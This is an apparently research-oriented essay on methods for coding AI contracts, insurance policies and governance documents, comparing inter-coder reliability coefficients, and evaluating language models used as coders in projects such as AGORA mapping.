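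Contract terms on model changes show why coders should copy qualifiers word for word. Before replacing a model, the contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to give the government access to the successor for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor version. According to Zava, if an outside developer retires the model, the contractor only has to pass on the notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor once it becomes available. A coder who entered "30 days" as the threshold and left the exceptions field empty would make the commitment look much firmer than it is.

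Coders need a different rule for missing terms when they code the EU's model contractual clauses for AI purchasing, which a group supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025. Public buyers can choose to attach these clauses to a main agreement, which is meant to cover matters such as payment and liability. If the clauses contain no liability cap, a coder therefore can't conclude that the contract lacks one. The clauses define permitted uses starting from an "intended purpose" that the buyer describes in an annex, an approach much closer to GSA's June draft than to its March draft.

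### "Any lawful purpose"

The permitted-use wording in the March draft resembled the US defense department's demand to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes," which had just caused a public dispute. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) describes GSA's draft as coming after this "very public breakup."

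The limits on "all lawful purposes" are in statutes and regulations, which the government can change without the supplier's consent, so the term is harder to code than its broad wording suggests. Anthropic's two exceptions would have stayed in place even if the law had changed.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department and published an excerpt that falls between these positions. The excerpt permits all lawful purposes but bars using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If the department relaxed its own policy, the restriction could shrink without any change to the contract's wording. A coder who asked only whether the contract restricts autonomous weapons would answer yes and miss this dependence. A better codebook would have coders record whether each restriction depends on an outside rule and,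 if so, who can change that rule.

GSA's March draft did more than permit lawful uses. It also stated that the system "must not refuse" requests because of the supplier's discretionary policies, but that this did not require retraining the model. A supplier might therefore have had to switch off a filter that enforced its usage policy, but not remove refusals the model had learned in training. The permitted-use field can't record this difference, so a codebook for AI contracts needs a question about technical restrictions as well as legal ones.

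Researchers should be cautious about coding such disputes from announcements. In October, GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic, and *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports a 40 percent discount on usage for federal agencies. Coding the February order as the end of the company's federal business would therefore have been a mistake. Much of what outsiders know about the disputed defense terms comes from statements by the two sides, and each had reasons to describe the contract in its own way.

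### What labeled contracts offer

Lawyers have already labeled commercial contracts on a large scale. In 2021, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues released the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (CUAD), with 510 contracts and more than 13,000 labels in 41 categories. The categories include audit rights, liability caps and termination for convenience, which is the right to end a contract without giving a reason. Annotators highlighted the words that supported each label, so users can check the labels. The team valued the work at more than $2 million, since people had reviewed each page at least four times.

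CUAD's labels help a reader find clauses but give little information about how strong those clauses are. For example, a right to inspect any record at any time and a right to check royalty payments once a year can both count as audit rights. None of the 41 categories covers training AI on a customer's data or testing a model after an update. Researchers coding AI contracts could reuse CUAD's method and some of its categories, but would have to write their own questions on those subjects.

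CUAD also gives an early indication of how hard the search is. When its best model was set to find 80 percent of the relevant passages, fewer than half of the passages it selected were relevant. The models tested are now very old, so this result doesn't show how well current ones would perform.

### Coding insurance for AI risks

Insurance policies are contracts too, and coders have to decide how to code risks that a policy doesn't mention. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products, endorsements (amendments to a policy) and exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations from the same evidence. They used language models to retrieve sources and check consistency, but a human made every final decision.

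| Code | Meaning | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | Public material expressly covers the threat | 243 |
| Silent | Neither covers nor excludes it; a claim would depend on disputed wording | 127 |
| Excluded | Expressly excludes the threat | 91 |
| No public position | Product is unrelated, or the evidence is insufficient | 969 |

Of the 461 combinations with a position, 52.7 percent are affirmative, though this isn't the share of AI losses that insurers would pay. Signed policies are generally not public, so Leung and colleagues used product pages, press releases and regulatory filings. Coders marked a threat such as "hallucination" as covered if a product page named it, even though the policy might contain conditions that defeat a claim. Leung and colleagues therefore call their affirmative count an upper bound and expect it would be substantially lower if coded from signed policies.

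Coders also entered "silent" when the only evidence for a position was a single report in the trade press, and for nine combinations in which the evidence was a forecast that large insurers would add exclusions. If the three coders still disagreed after discussion, they chose the more cautious code, which could turn a disputed "affirmative" or "excluded" into "silent." The category therefore mixes ambiguous contracts, thin evidence and unresolved disagreement, and a separate code for each would have been more useful. The section on coding gives no agreement rate, so readers can't tell how often the coders needed the tie-breaking rule.

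"No public position" has a similar problem because it covers both products unrelated to a threat and products on which the team found too little evidence. Not all 969 combinations are therefore gaps in coverage.

A few broad phrases also account for much of the affirmative count. Under the team's rules, general wording such as "AI Agent Failure" counts as covering every threat it plausibly captures. Two of the 26 products account for 85 of the 243 affirmative codes. A standard exclusion that any US insurer using the industry's common forms can adopt received only three "excluded" codes, because the coders read its public wording narrowly. One insurer's broader exclusion received 39. The counts measure how many listed threats a text appears to apply to, not how many customers have it in their policies.

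I think the marketing rule is defensible because other researchers can repeat it, but it only measures advertising. Coding an AI supplier's sales page as if it were the signed contract would also substitute advertising for the thing being studied, and would be harder to defend.

### Which contracts the public can read

Treaties have a public register, but most AI contracts don't. Researchers get them through several channels, each of which favors certain texts.

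Standard clauses and solicitations are the easiest procurement documents to find because governments publish them for bidders. They show what a buyer asked for, but not the waivers and special terms that a supplier with bargaining power obtained. A sample of them would therefore make contracts look more uniform than they are, and probably more favorable to the buyer.

The US government publishes data on its contract awards, including the supplier and the amount, but usually not the signed text. Researchers can request the text under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies may withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. National security contracts may be classified altogether. The contracts that raise the hardest questions about military use are therefore among the least likely to enter a dataset in full.

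CUAD's contracts came instead from companies' filings with the US securities regulator. Listed companies must file contracts that are material to their business, but generally not those they make in the ordinary course of business. The filings may therefore include a company's largest licensing deal but will not include its routine chatbot subscription. Filed contracts also tend to be more complex and more heavily negotiated than most.

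Companies can redact some confidential terms from these filings. In CUAD, redacted text can appear as asterisks, underscores or blank spaces. Redactions often remove details that coders need, such as prices, deadlines and performance levels. Redacted terms need their own code, because entering "none" would record a hidden threshold as absent.

Other contract terms become public through disputes, as the OpenAI excerpt did. The party that publishes an excerpt chooses where it begins and ends, and the rest of the contract may contain a definition or an order of precedence that changes the excerpt's meaning. Coders can use the excerpt for the fields it covers but should mark the others "not published."

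Unpublished contracts can leave the true frequency of a contract term uncertain. Suppose an agency has signed 100 AI contracts and published 30, of which 24 (80 percent) give it a right to audit the supplier. Across all 100 contracts, the share could be anywhere from 24 percent, if none of the unpublished contracts includes that right, to 94 percent, if all of them do. Coding the 30 published contracts more carefully wouldn't narrow that range. The agency would have to release more contracts, or at least disclose whether the unpublished ones include an audit right.

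Some governments publish far more of their contracts. Since 2011, most public contracts in Slovakia have taken effect only after the authorities published them online, which gives researchers something close to the treaty register. The rule doesn't reveal contracts between private companies, but it lets researchers studying public purchasing start with a list that doesn't depend on which contracts somebody chose to disclose.

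## Measuring agreement between coders

A table of coded contracts or policies is reliable only if a second team, given the same texts and codebook, would produce much the same table. Projects test this by comparing the answers of coders who worked independently. They report the result on different scales, so the 4 percent disagreement among Koremenos's coders is not directly comparable with Poudyal's kappa of 0.395, which is corrected for chance.

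*Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) names three kinds of reliability. Stability means that the same coder gives the same answers at different times, reproducibility means that different coders give the same answers, and accuracy means that the codes match a known standard. Governance documents rarely come with a known standard, so projects usually test reproducibility.

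### Four measures of one rare tag

Suppose two coders read 100 AI laws and decide whether each one should get the tag "whistleblower protection." They answer as follows:

| | Coder B applies the tag | Coder B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A applies the tag | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Coder A does not | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of documents on which the coders match:

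Percent agreement = (2 + 90) / 100 = 92 percent

Percent agreement is easy to understand, but it is also easy to score high on when a tag is rare. Someone who left the tag off all 100 laws without reading them would agree with either coder 94 percent of the time, more often than the two coders agreed with each other.

Chance-corrected measures subtract the agreement that random coding would produce. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both have this form:

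Coefficient = (Pa − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Pa is the observed agreement, here 0.92, and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 if the coders always match and 0 if they match only as often as the formula for Pe predicts.

For Cohen's kappa, Pe is the agreement we would see if each coder used the tag as often as before but assigned it to documents at random. Both coders apply it to 6 percent of the laws, so:

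Pe = (0.06 × 0.06) + (0.94 × 0.94) = 0.887

Kappa = (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29

Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement. It equals 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives a short version for two coders, a yes-or-no question and no missing answers:

Alpha = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (n0 × n1)

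Here n is the total number of codes (200, because each coder assigned 100), d is the number of documents on which the coders differ (8), and n0 and n1 are the numbers of "no" and "yes" codes (188 and 12).

Alpha = 1 − (199 × 8) / (188 × 12) = 0.29

Gwet's AC1 has a different chance term. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, assumes that coders know the answer for some documents and guess on the others as if flipping a coin. Only documents on which somebody guesses can produce chance agreement. Nobody can observe the guesses, so Gwet estimates how common they are from how evenly the coders use the two answers. If p is the average share of "yes" codes, he puts the probability that at least one coder guesses at 4p(1 − p). Half of those documents would end in a match, which gives:

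Pe = 2p(1 − p) = 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.113

AC1 = (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113) = 0.91

The same 200 codes therefore give a coefficient of 0.29 or 0.91.

### Which assumption causes the gap

Under kappa's assumption, coders working at random would match on about 89 of the 100 laws. The real coders matched on 92, so they gained about three matches out of a possible 11. Under Gwet's assumption, chance accounts for about 11 matches, so the coders gained about 81 out of a possible 89. The dispute is about how to interpret the 90 laws that both coders left untagged. Gwet treats an uneven split between "yes" and "no" as a sign that the coders were mostly certain, whereas under kappa and alpha the same split makes chance matches on "no" likely.

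Gwet supports his position with an example in which two raters sort 125 people into "plus" and "minus." Both rate 118 people plus, they disagree on the other seven, and they never agree on a minus. Agreement is 94.4 percent, but Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa and alpha, is −0.03, slightly worse than chance. Gwet finds it absurd to call these raters unreliable. His complaint is fair, but nothing in the data shows that they can recognize a minus.

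Feng and Zhao (2016), in *Do Not Force Agreement*, add that coders can be expected to guess more on harder tasks, so a good measure of chance agreement should rise with difficulty. They cite an experiment and a simulation in which alpha's estimate of chance agreement fell as coding became harder, while AC1's rose. In their view, alpha's correction mostly reflects how unevenly the answers are spread across categories. They report Krippendorff's reply that reliability data need enough variation to be informative, and answer that the problem persists even in data that meet his criterion for sufficient variation.

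I think the most damaging objection to AC1 comes from Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. If both coders use the tag equally often, AC1's term for chance agreement, 2p(1 − p), is exactly the probability that they would disagree when coding at random. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, and it can be high even when the two coders' answers are unrelated. In one of the paper's examples, two raters each say "yes" to 90 percent of cases and agree on 80 percent, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. AC1 is still 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

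The same test works on the whistleblower tag. The last column shows roughly what each measure would be if both coders picked six laws out of a hat:

| Measure | Agreement expected by chance | Actual coders | Coders picking six laws at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | No correction | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Kappa | 0.887 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Alpha | 0.887 | 0.29 | 0 |
| AC1 | 0.113 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

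An AC1 of 0.91 is only slightly better than the 0.87 that random tagging would score. Gwet's formula also assumes that unsure coders guess as if flipping a coin, which fits tagging poorly. A coder who can't decide whether a law protects whistleblowers will often leave the tag off. These guesses make the answers more lopsided, and the formula treats lopsided answers as a sign of certainty.

Hayes and Krippendorff, who support alpha, object that kappa gives coders a higher score for using a tag at different rates. If coder A had tagged ten laws and coder B only two of those ten, they would still differ on eight laws and alpha would stay at 0.29. But kappa would rise to 0.31, even though A now uses the tag five times as often as B. The gap between kappa and alpha is small here but grows as the coders' rates move apart.

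Alpha is also more flexible, because it works with any number of coders, with missing answers and with ordered categories. Order matters for a field such as verb strength, because confusing "firm" with "advisory" is a smaller error than confusing "firm" with "permission." In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five observers used a four-point scale to rate how competitive newspaper articles made a political challenger look. Alpha was 0.48 when every mismatch counted the same and 0.76 when smaller mismatches counted less. A team should use the ordered version only if the categories have an order, and should make that choice before it sees the results.

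According to *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024), alpha dominates in communication research and kappa in other fields, though complaints about both have grown since 2013.

For most work on AI governance, I'd report alpha or kappa as the main figure, because researchers often care most about the rare provisions. When one coder tagged a law, the other did so only two times in six, so a list of "laws that protect whistleblowers" would depend heavily on who compiled it. Much less reliable codes are enough to show that most AI laws lack such protection, because the share of laws with the tag is between 2 and 10 percent however the team settles the eight disputes. Whichever coefficient a team prefers, it should publish the four counts in the first table so that readers can calculate the other coefficients.

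### Real tasks and verbal labels

The rare-tag problem is common. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 political science studies and independently coded 100 texts per question. They agreed 90 percent of the time on average about whether a text concerned commercial issues, but alpha was only 0.37. They agreed 88 percent of the time on fiscal policy, with an alpha of 0.73. Raw agreement was above 85 percent and alpha below 0.45 in the four studies where fewer than 14 percent of the labels were positive.

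A low alpha for a rare tag is also unstable. If one of the whistleblower coders had changed a single "no" to match the other's "yes," alpha would have risen from 0.29 to 0.43.

Researchers often translate coefficients into words. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* reproduces the best-known scale, by Landis and Koch, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate," 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect." Landis and Koch acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary. They designed the scale for kappa, and Vach and Gerke argue against applying it to AC1, which usually gives higher values. On this scale, the whistleblower codes would be "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

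Krippendorff's thresholds are stricter. *Inter-Coder Agreement* explains that he asks for an alpha of at least 0.80 and accepts values down to 0.67 only for tentative conclusions. These thresholds are also conventions, so a team should set its minimum according to how much harm a wrong code would do. Errors do more harm when the codes decide a company's grade than when they help a reader search a database.

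A project that rewrites the codes with the lowest agreement could pick different ones depending on which coefficient it uses. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of personality disorder diagnoses, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.600 and an AC1 of 0.840 for the same disorder, while another pair had 0.737 and 0.820. The first pair's agreement was therefore lower than the second's by kappa but higher by AC1.

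### AGORA's reliability test

For AGORA, Arnold and colleagues gave 21 documents to two annotator-validator pairs with no members in common, and each pair completed the whole tagging process. The test is unusually informative because it shows whether a different pair would have produced the same finished record, which users of the data need to know.

The reported AC1 averages 0.83 and ranges from 0.43 to 1 across tags. Another reported coefficient, Guilford's g, averages 91.4 and ranges from 71.4 to 1.

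The two coefficients appear to be mislabeled. The figures reported as g look like simple percent agreement, since 71.4 percent is 15 out of 21. For a yes-or-no tag, Guilford's g is twice the agreement minus one. Applying that formula to 91.4 and 71.4 percent gives 0.83 and 0.43, the values reported as AC1. True AC1 would be that low only if coders applied the tags to half the documents, and most AGORA tags are much rarer.

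If this reading is right, the true AC1 is higher than 0.83, but kappa is probably much lower. AGORA's documents had an average of 10.2 of the 77 tags, or about 13 percent. If the test documents were similar, 91.4 percent agreement would correspond to an AC1 of about 0.89 and a kappa of about 0.63 for all tagging decisions combined. These are my estimates, not published results. The average kappa for individual tags could be lower still, because coders also raise the combined figure by knowing which tags are common.

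A tag can get a perfect agreement score because neither pair used it on any of the 21 documents. In that case, AC1 would be 1, and kappa would be undefined because its formula would divide zero by zero. A tag that belongs on 5 percent of documents would appear about once in a sample this size, so the test can't show whether annotators recognize it.

At the bottom of the range, the two pairs differed on six of the 21 documents. Anyone analyzing a single AGORA tag would want the agreement figure for that tag, because agreement on it could be very poor even if the average across all 77 tags is high. The test also predates AGORA's move to tagging by segment. Agreement on segments could be lower, because two annotators may find the same topic in a law but attach it to different passages.

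### The White House commitments study

In Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments, two authors independently scored every company on every indicator. Their scores matched in 363 of 480 cases, or 75.6 percent, which Wang and colleagues call "substantial agreement."

The study doesn't report a chance-corrected coefficient, but we can estimate one. The average final score was 53.3 percent. If both coders also gave a positive score about 53 percent of the time, they would match by chance on about half the judgments:

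Pe = (0.533 × 0.533) + (0.467 × 0.467) = 0.502

Kappa = (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) = 0.51

This estimate is fairly robust. If one coder had given positive scores 45 percent of the time and the other 61 percent, kappa would be 0.52. AC1 is also about 0.51, since the two coefficients are nearly equal when "yes" and "no" are equally common. This agreement is "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale. It is far better than the whistleblower coders' 0.29, even though those coders' raw agreement was 16 percentage points higher.

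The other 117 scores were in dispute, an average of about seven per company, and all four authors settled them by discussion. One indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, and the three highest-scoring companies are one indicator apart, so their order could easily depend on how those discussions went. Large gaps between companies are much less likely to depend on the discussions.

The 75.6 percent agreement may understate how well the final criteria work. Wang and colleagues developed specific criteria for each indicator as they scored and found disagreements, so the initial scores came partly from a less developed codebook. For example, to meet the criteria for "empowering" trust and safety teams, a company must identify such a team and show that it has adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Two new coders using the finished criteria might agree more often, but they would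 lack the authors' knowledge of the project, which could lower agreement. A new test would be needed to determine which effect is larger.

### Checking, double coding and reconciliation

Having a second reader check the first coder's answers, as AGORA's validators do, takes less work than coding everything twice, but it doesn't measure reproducibility. A checker who sees "no deadline" in a cell has a reason to accept it, particularly if the text is ambiguous, and may not search as hard as someone filling in an empty cell. If the checker changes 3 percent of the answers, the team knows its correction rate but can't infer that two independent coders would have agreed on the other 97 percent. The same applies when a person approves codes proposed by a language model.

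When two coders work independently, the team can measure reliability by comparing their codes before anyone discusses them. Reconciling the disagreements afterward can make the data much more accurate. Suppose each coder gets 10 percent of yes-or-no codes wrong, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 18 percent of the codes and make the same mistake on 1 percent. If a reconciler settles nine out of ten disagreements correctly, the final error rate is 2.8 percent (the shared mistakes plus a tenth of the disagreements).

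In this example the final data are much better than either coder's, but the coders agreed only 82 percent of the time. A project that reported "100 percent agreement after discussion" would hide that initial disagreement. Discussion also brings in things the codebook doesn't contain, such as a coder's legal training or a senior colleague's view of what "appropriate" means, so another team using the same codebook could resolve the same disputes differently. Nakamura and colleagues avoided such discussions because they wanted to test only what the written instructions conveyed.

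A team can show that reconciled codes are reproducible only by having different people repeat the entire process, as AGORA did. Few projects have the resources to do this for every document, but repeating it on a sample is enough.

### Running a reliability test

The agreement test should follow a training round in which coders practice on documents outside the test sample, compare answers and help rewrite unclear instructions. Nakamura and colleagues revised the instructions for one task, coding how often texts discussed an adversary's domestic politics, by adding clearer definitions, rules for inclusion and exclusion, and guidance on mixed cases. Alpha among the three human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64. The coders had written the new instructions themselves and recoded the same texts, so some of the gain could come from familiarity. A stricter test would use new texts and, ideally, coders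 who had no part in writing the codebook.

After training, the team freezes the codebook and draws a random sample for blind double coding, in which neither coder can see the other's answers. Hayes and Krippendorff add that coders should have skills common enough that other researchers can find similar coders. If only the two lawyers who designed a codebook can apply it consistently, outsiders can't reproduce the data.

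Coders should also find the relevant passages themselves if the coding task includes finding them. Suppose one coder identifies 40 commitments in a company's policy, another identifies 50, and 35 appear on both lists. A measure of agreement on the codes for those 35 would leave out the 20 commitments that only one coder found. The team should report the overlap (35 of 55, or 64 percent) alongside agreement on the codes.

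Each variable needs its own agreement coefficient. Coders will nearly always agree on a document's date and issuer, so averaging those fields with "who decides" and "exceptions" would overstate agreement on the difficult fields. If agreement on one variable is low, the team can still use the others. It can rewrite the weak variable's instructions, merge categories that coders confuse, or drop the variable from the analysis.

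The right sample size depends on how rare the codes are. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a medical imaging study, calculated that it needed 59 cases to test its readers' kappa against a benchmark of 0.50. If a tag applies to 6 percent of AI laws, a sample of 59 would include only three or four laws with that tag. A team would have to double-code 500 laws to expect 30 with it. The team could instead search for keywords to find more documents that probably have the tag, but it should report these separately, because making the tag more common in the sample also changes kappa and alpha. A team studying only 16 companies can double-code everything instead of sampling.

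A confidence interval shows how much a coefficient could vary depending on which documents were sampled. For the whistleblower tag, a standard approximation gives a 95 percent interval for kappa from about −0.07 to 0.65, so even a sample of 100 documents is too small to distinguish coders who are no better than chance from coders who are fairly reliable. With 400 documents and the same pattern of answers, the interval would run from about 0.11 to 0.47.

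Hayes and Krippendorff recommend calculating intervals for alpha by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing judgments and recalculating alpha each time. In their newspaper example, alpha was 0.76, with an interval from 0.71 to 0.81. There was about a 1 percent chance that the true value was below the looser standard of 0.70, and about a 95 percent chance that it was below the stricter standard of 0.80.

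The bootstrap should draw whole documents rather than individual segments, because segments of one statute resemble each other. When the data contain several versions of a company's policy, it should draw whole companies, because successive versions may repeat whole pages.

The team should publish each coder's original answers together with the codebook. Nakamura and colleagues had to reconstruct most of the codebooks they used from descriptions in the original articles because few were available. Among the AI projects, Wang and colleagues publish the final score and a justification for every judgment, but not the two coders' initial scores, which are needed to calculate kappa. Poudyal's dataset includes these initial scores.

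### When coders agree and are wrong

High agreement shows that coders apply a rule the same way, but the rule may still be wrong. Two coders who rely on the same law firm's summary of SB 53 could copy the same mistake about who must report an incident and still agree perfectly. Coders with similar training may also share an assumption that a reader from another country or profession would question.

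A team can raise agreement by making its data worse. Nakamura and colleagues warn against forcing unclear texts into a category, for example by coding every doubtful case as "no." Coders would agree more often, but the data would no longer distinguish a policy that lacks a commitment from one that states it ambiguously. Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues go further in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* and reject the conventional view that codes must be reliable before they can be valid. If a text supports two readings, they argue, coders who disagree about it may both be right. This argument is persuasive for a phrase such as "empowering trust and safety teams," but a project can't use it to excuse every low coefficient, since careless coding and a vague codebook also produce disagreement. The coders' written reasons help to separate these cases, because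 if both coders can point to words that support their answers, the text is probably ambiguous.

Replacing judgment with a mechanical rule is the easiest way to get perfect agreement. A codebook could define a firm commitment as any sentence in which a company writes "we will." Every coder would then code Anthropic's promise to publish Risk Reports and its weaker promise to work toward outside review the same way. Alpha would be 1, but the codes would not capture the difference in strength they were supposed to measure.

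## Using language models as coders

Language models can code documents much faster and more cheaply than people can. In *Executable Governance for AI*, Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) used language models to extract rules from four documents, including part of the EU's AI Act and Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard. The models cost about $20 in total. An experienced annotator typically needs five to eight minutes per rule, so the same work would have taken a person 32 to 51 hours. But a model that misreads a question will probably misread it the same way throughout the collection, whereas careless errors by several human coders partly cancel out.

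### The codebook becomes the prompt

In a typical pipeline, researchers put the codebook into the prompt (the model's written instructions), add a document or passage, and ask for a code together with a quotation that supports it. People then check a sample of the codes. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, used this method to find out which AI risks the world's largest companies publicly acknowledge. They took the 100 largest listed companies and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900, and proceeded as follows:

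1. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model screened the search results, but a person decided which to include.
2. They searched the documents for 165 terms related to AI and its risks, which produced 7,085 passages.
3. GPT-5.2 coded whether each passage acknowledged an AI risk and, if so, which of 24 listed risks. It also returned a supporting quotation and a confidence rating.
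4. Human coders independently coded a random sample of 500 passages.
5. For each company and risk, a person reviewed the model's codes and the evidence, and made the final decision.

A reviewer can easily catch a wrong "yes" by checking whether the quotation supports it, but a wrong "no" has no quotation to check. This matters here because the main findings are the shares of companies that acknowledged no AI risk, which were 32 percent of the 100 largest and an estimated 62 percent of the largest 1,000. A company could be wrongly included in that group if the team didn't find the right document, none of the 165 terms matched, or the model missed a relevant passage. Saeri and colleagues reduced the first problem by inviting companies to add missing documents, but only 16 of the 173 they reached replied.

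Passage length also affects the codes. When Datla and colleagues gave their models single sentences, the extracted rules lacked qualifiers from neighboring sentences. Overlapping windows of text produced many duplicates, and whole paragraphs worked best.

### The MIT and Georgetown map of AGORA

The largest project to code AI governance documents this way uses AGORA, the collection of mostly American laws and policies. In a pilot, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2025), Mylius, Slattery and colleagues set out to classify more than 950 AGORA documents by the risks, sectors and actors they cover. According to CSET, the Georgetown center that worked on the pilot with MIT's AI Risk Initiative, the team compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5. CSET's April 2026 update of the same title covered more than 1,000 documents and added categories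 such as the stage of an AI system's life that a document governs.

The model gives every document a coverage score for each of 24 risks:

| Score | Rule for a risk |
|---|---|
| 1, none | The document does not mention the risk |
| 2, minimal | A few sentences at most, with no specific measures |
| 3, good | Explicit measures with clear procedures, typically a paragraph or more |

According to learnbydoingwithsteven's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a newsletter summary of the update, the scale originally had five points. The team shortened it to make scores more reliable and rewrote the prompts to reduce overconfident scoring.

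Six documents are enough to rule out a bad model but far too few to estimate its error rate on each risk. If a risk appears in 5 percent of documents, six random documents have a 74 percent chance of containing no example of it.

The model's best-known error concerns "governance failure," the risk that rules and oversight fail to keep pace with AI. Under an explicit scoring rule, a law that creates an oversight board doesn't address this risk unless it describes how such oversight might fail. The model still tended to mark this risk as present wherever a document used the language of governance, which appears almost everywhere in a collection of governance documents.

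In the pilot, governance failure ranked as the most covered risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns in a note in its *AI Governance Map* that the model's understanding of the term is "not correct enough" to support that conclusion. Another of the project's results pages still lists governance failure second without the note, although it includes a warning that the model over-attributes coverage and that the scores indicate only broad patterns. Someone who copied the ranking from that page could easily report a finding that the team withdraws in the note. The team says it uses spot-checks to find misclassifications and that a systematic validation study is under way.

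### What a later study inherited

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* takes these codes for 684 federal documents and compares them with the judgments of 272 experts, who rated how vulnerable each sector is to each risk on a scale from 1 to 5. For every pair of a risk and a sector, it calculates a gap:

Gap = (expert rating − 1) / 4 − sector share

The sector share is the proportion of documents mentioning the risk that also mention the sector. If experts rate finance at 5 for fraud, and 20 percent of the documents on fraud mention finance, the gap is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. The study combines a sector's 24 gaps into one score that gives large gaps extra weight. Finance scores highest. The experts' median rating for it was "extremely vulnerable" on 17 of the 24 risks, but the model coded only 93 of the 684 documents as mentioning it.

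The sector share depends entirely on the model's codes, which by the study's own account need more validation. Governance failure appears in 267 documents, more than any other risk except security vulnerabilities, and the study's summary lists governance among the risks that receive more attention. As a robustness check, the study recalculates the scores without AI welfare, a risk that no document mentions. Recalculating them without governance failure would have been more useful, given the warning.

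The study also seems to contain a labeling error. Its appendix swaps the definitions of "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" and cyberattacks and weapons. It also numbers fraud 4.2, whereas Saeri and colleagues, who use the same list of risks, number it 4.3. If the labels were also swapped in the analysis, the 20 percent is the proportion of documents on *weapons and cyberattacks* that mention finance, which would be much less surprising. Checking the model's codes against human codes wouldn't reveal this kind of mistake, because the mistake happens after the coding.

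### Agreeing with people more than they agree with each other

Saeri and colleagues compared their model's codes with those of several human coders. Cohen's kappa for whether a passage acknowledges any AI risk ranged from 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and each human, and from 0.43 to 0.72 between pairs of humans. For the specific risks, they used Jaccard similarity, the number of risks both coders chose divided by the number at least one chose. It ranged from 0.51 to 0.76 between the model and each human, and from 0.48 to 0.64 between pairs of humans.

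This is good evidence that replacing one of the human coders with the model would not have made the passage codes less reproducible, but weaker evidence that the codes are right. Suppose half of all passages acknowledge a risk, each human codes 85 percent of passages correctly, the model codes 95 percent correctly, and their errors are unrelated. Two humans would then agree on 74.5 percent of passages, and the model would agree with each human on 81.5 percent. A model more accurate than the human coders would therefore produce the pattern that Saeri and colleagues found.

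A shared mistake could also make the model agree with human coders more often than they agree with each other. This would happen if the human coders usually counted the phrase "responsible AI" as acknowledging a risk, although the codebook says they shouldn't, and the model always counted it. The model would then be wrong every time. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of responses to AI incidents, reports a Jaccard similarity of 0.66 between its two annotators and of 0.76 and 0.81 between them and the model, but adds that these figures don't establish that every classification is correct.

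The kappas also measure agreement only on the passage codes. Turning those codes into findings about companies took another human step, and the methods section gives no agreement figure for it.

Nakamura and colleagues had three people and 13 models code the same texts from 14 political science studies. In the seven tasks on which the humans agreed better, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an average alpha with the humans of 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven tasks, the humans' alpha was 0.28 and the models' was 0.29 to 0.44.

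Nakamura and colleagues then set aside one human at a time and checked whether the other two agreed. In the more reliable tasks, the models' agreement with the remaining human averaged about 0.89 on texts where the other two agreed and 0.66 on texts where they disagreed. The models also disagreed with each other mostly on those texts. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts or instructions, so a human code shouldn't automatically be considered correct when it differs from a model's.

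That conclusion is persuasive for coders who have only the written instructions, but less so for a trained team. The three human coders had no practice round, and Nakamura and colleagues expect that trained coders would have agreed more. A language model also helped write most of the codebooks, which may have made the instructions easier for models to follow.

For texts that remain ambiguous, they propose counting them all as "no," then all as "yes," and reporting the range between the two results. To avoid reading every text for ambiguity, the team can use disagreement between models as a first estimate of ambiguity and correct it with a random sample that people have reviewed.

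### Some fields are much harder than others

Datla and colleagues had two people code each passage independently before a senior reviewer settled disagreements. The two coders' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.83 on whether a passage contains a rule, 0.76 on whether anyone could test compliance with it, and 0.64 on the hazard it addresses. Their agreement on the actors it applies to, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.63. Identifying who has to act can be hard because the text often names the actor elsewhere.

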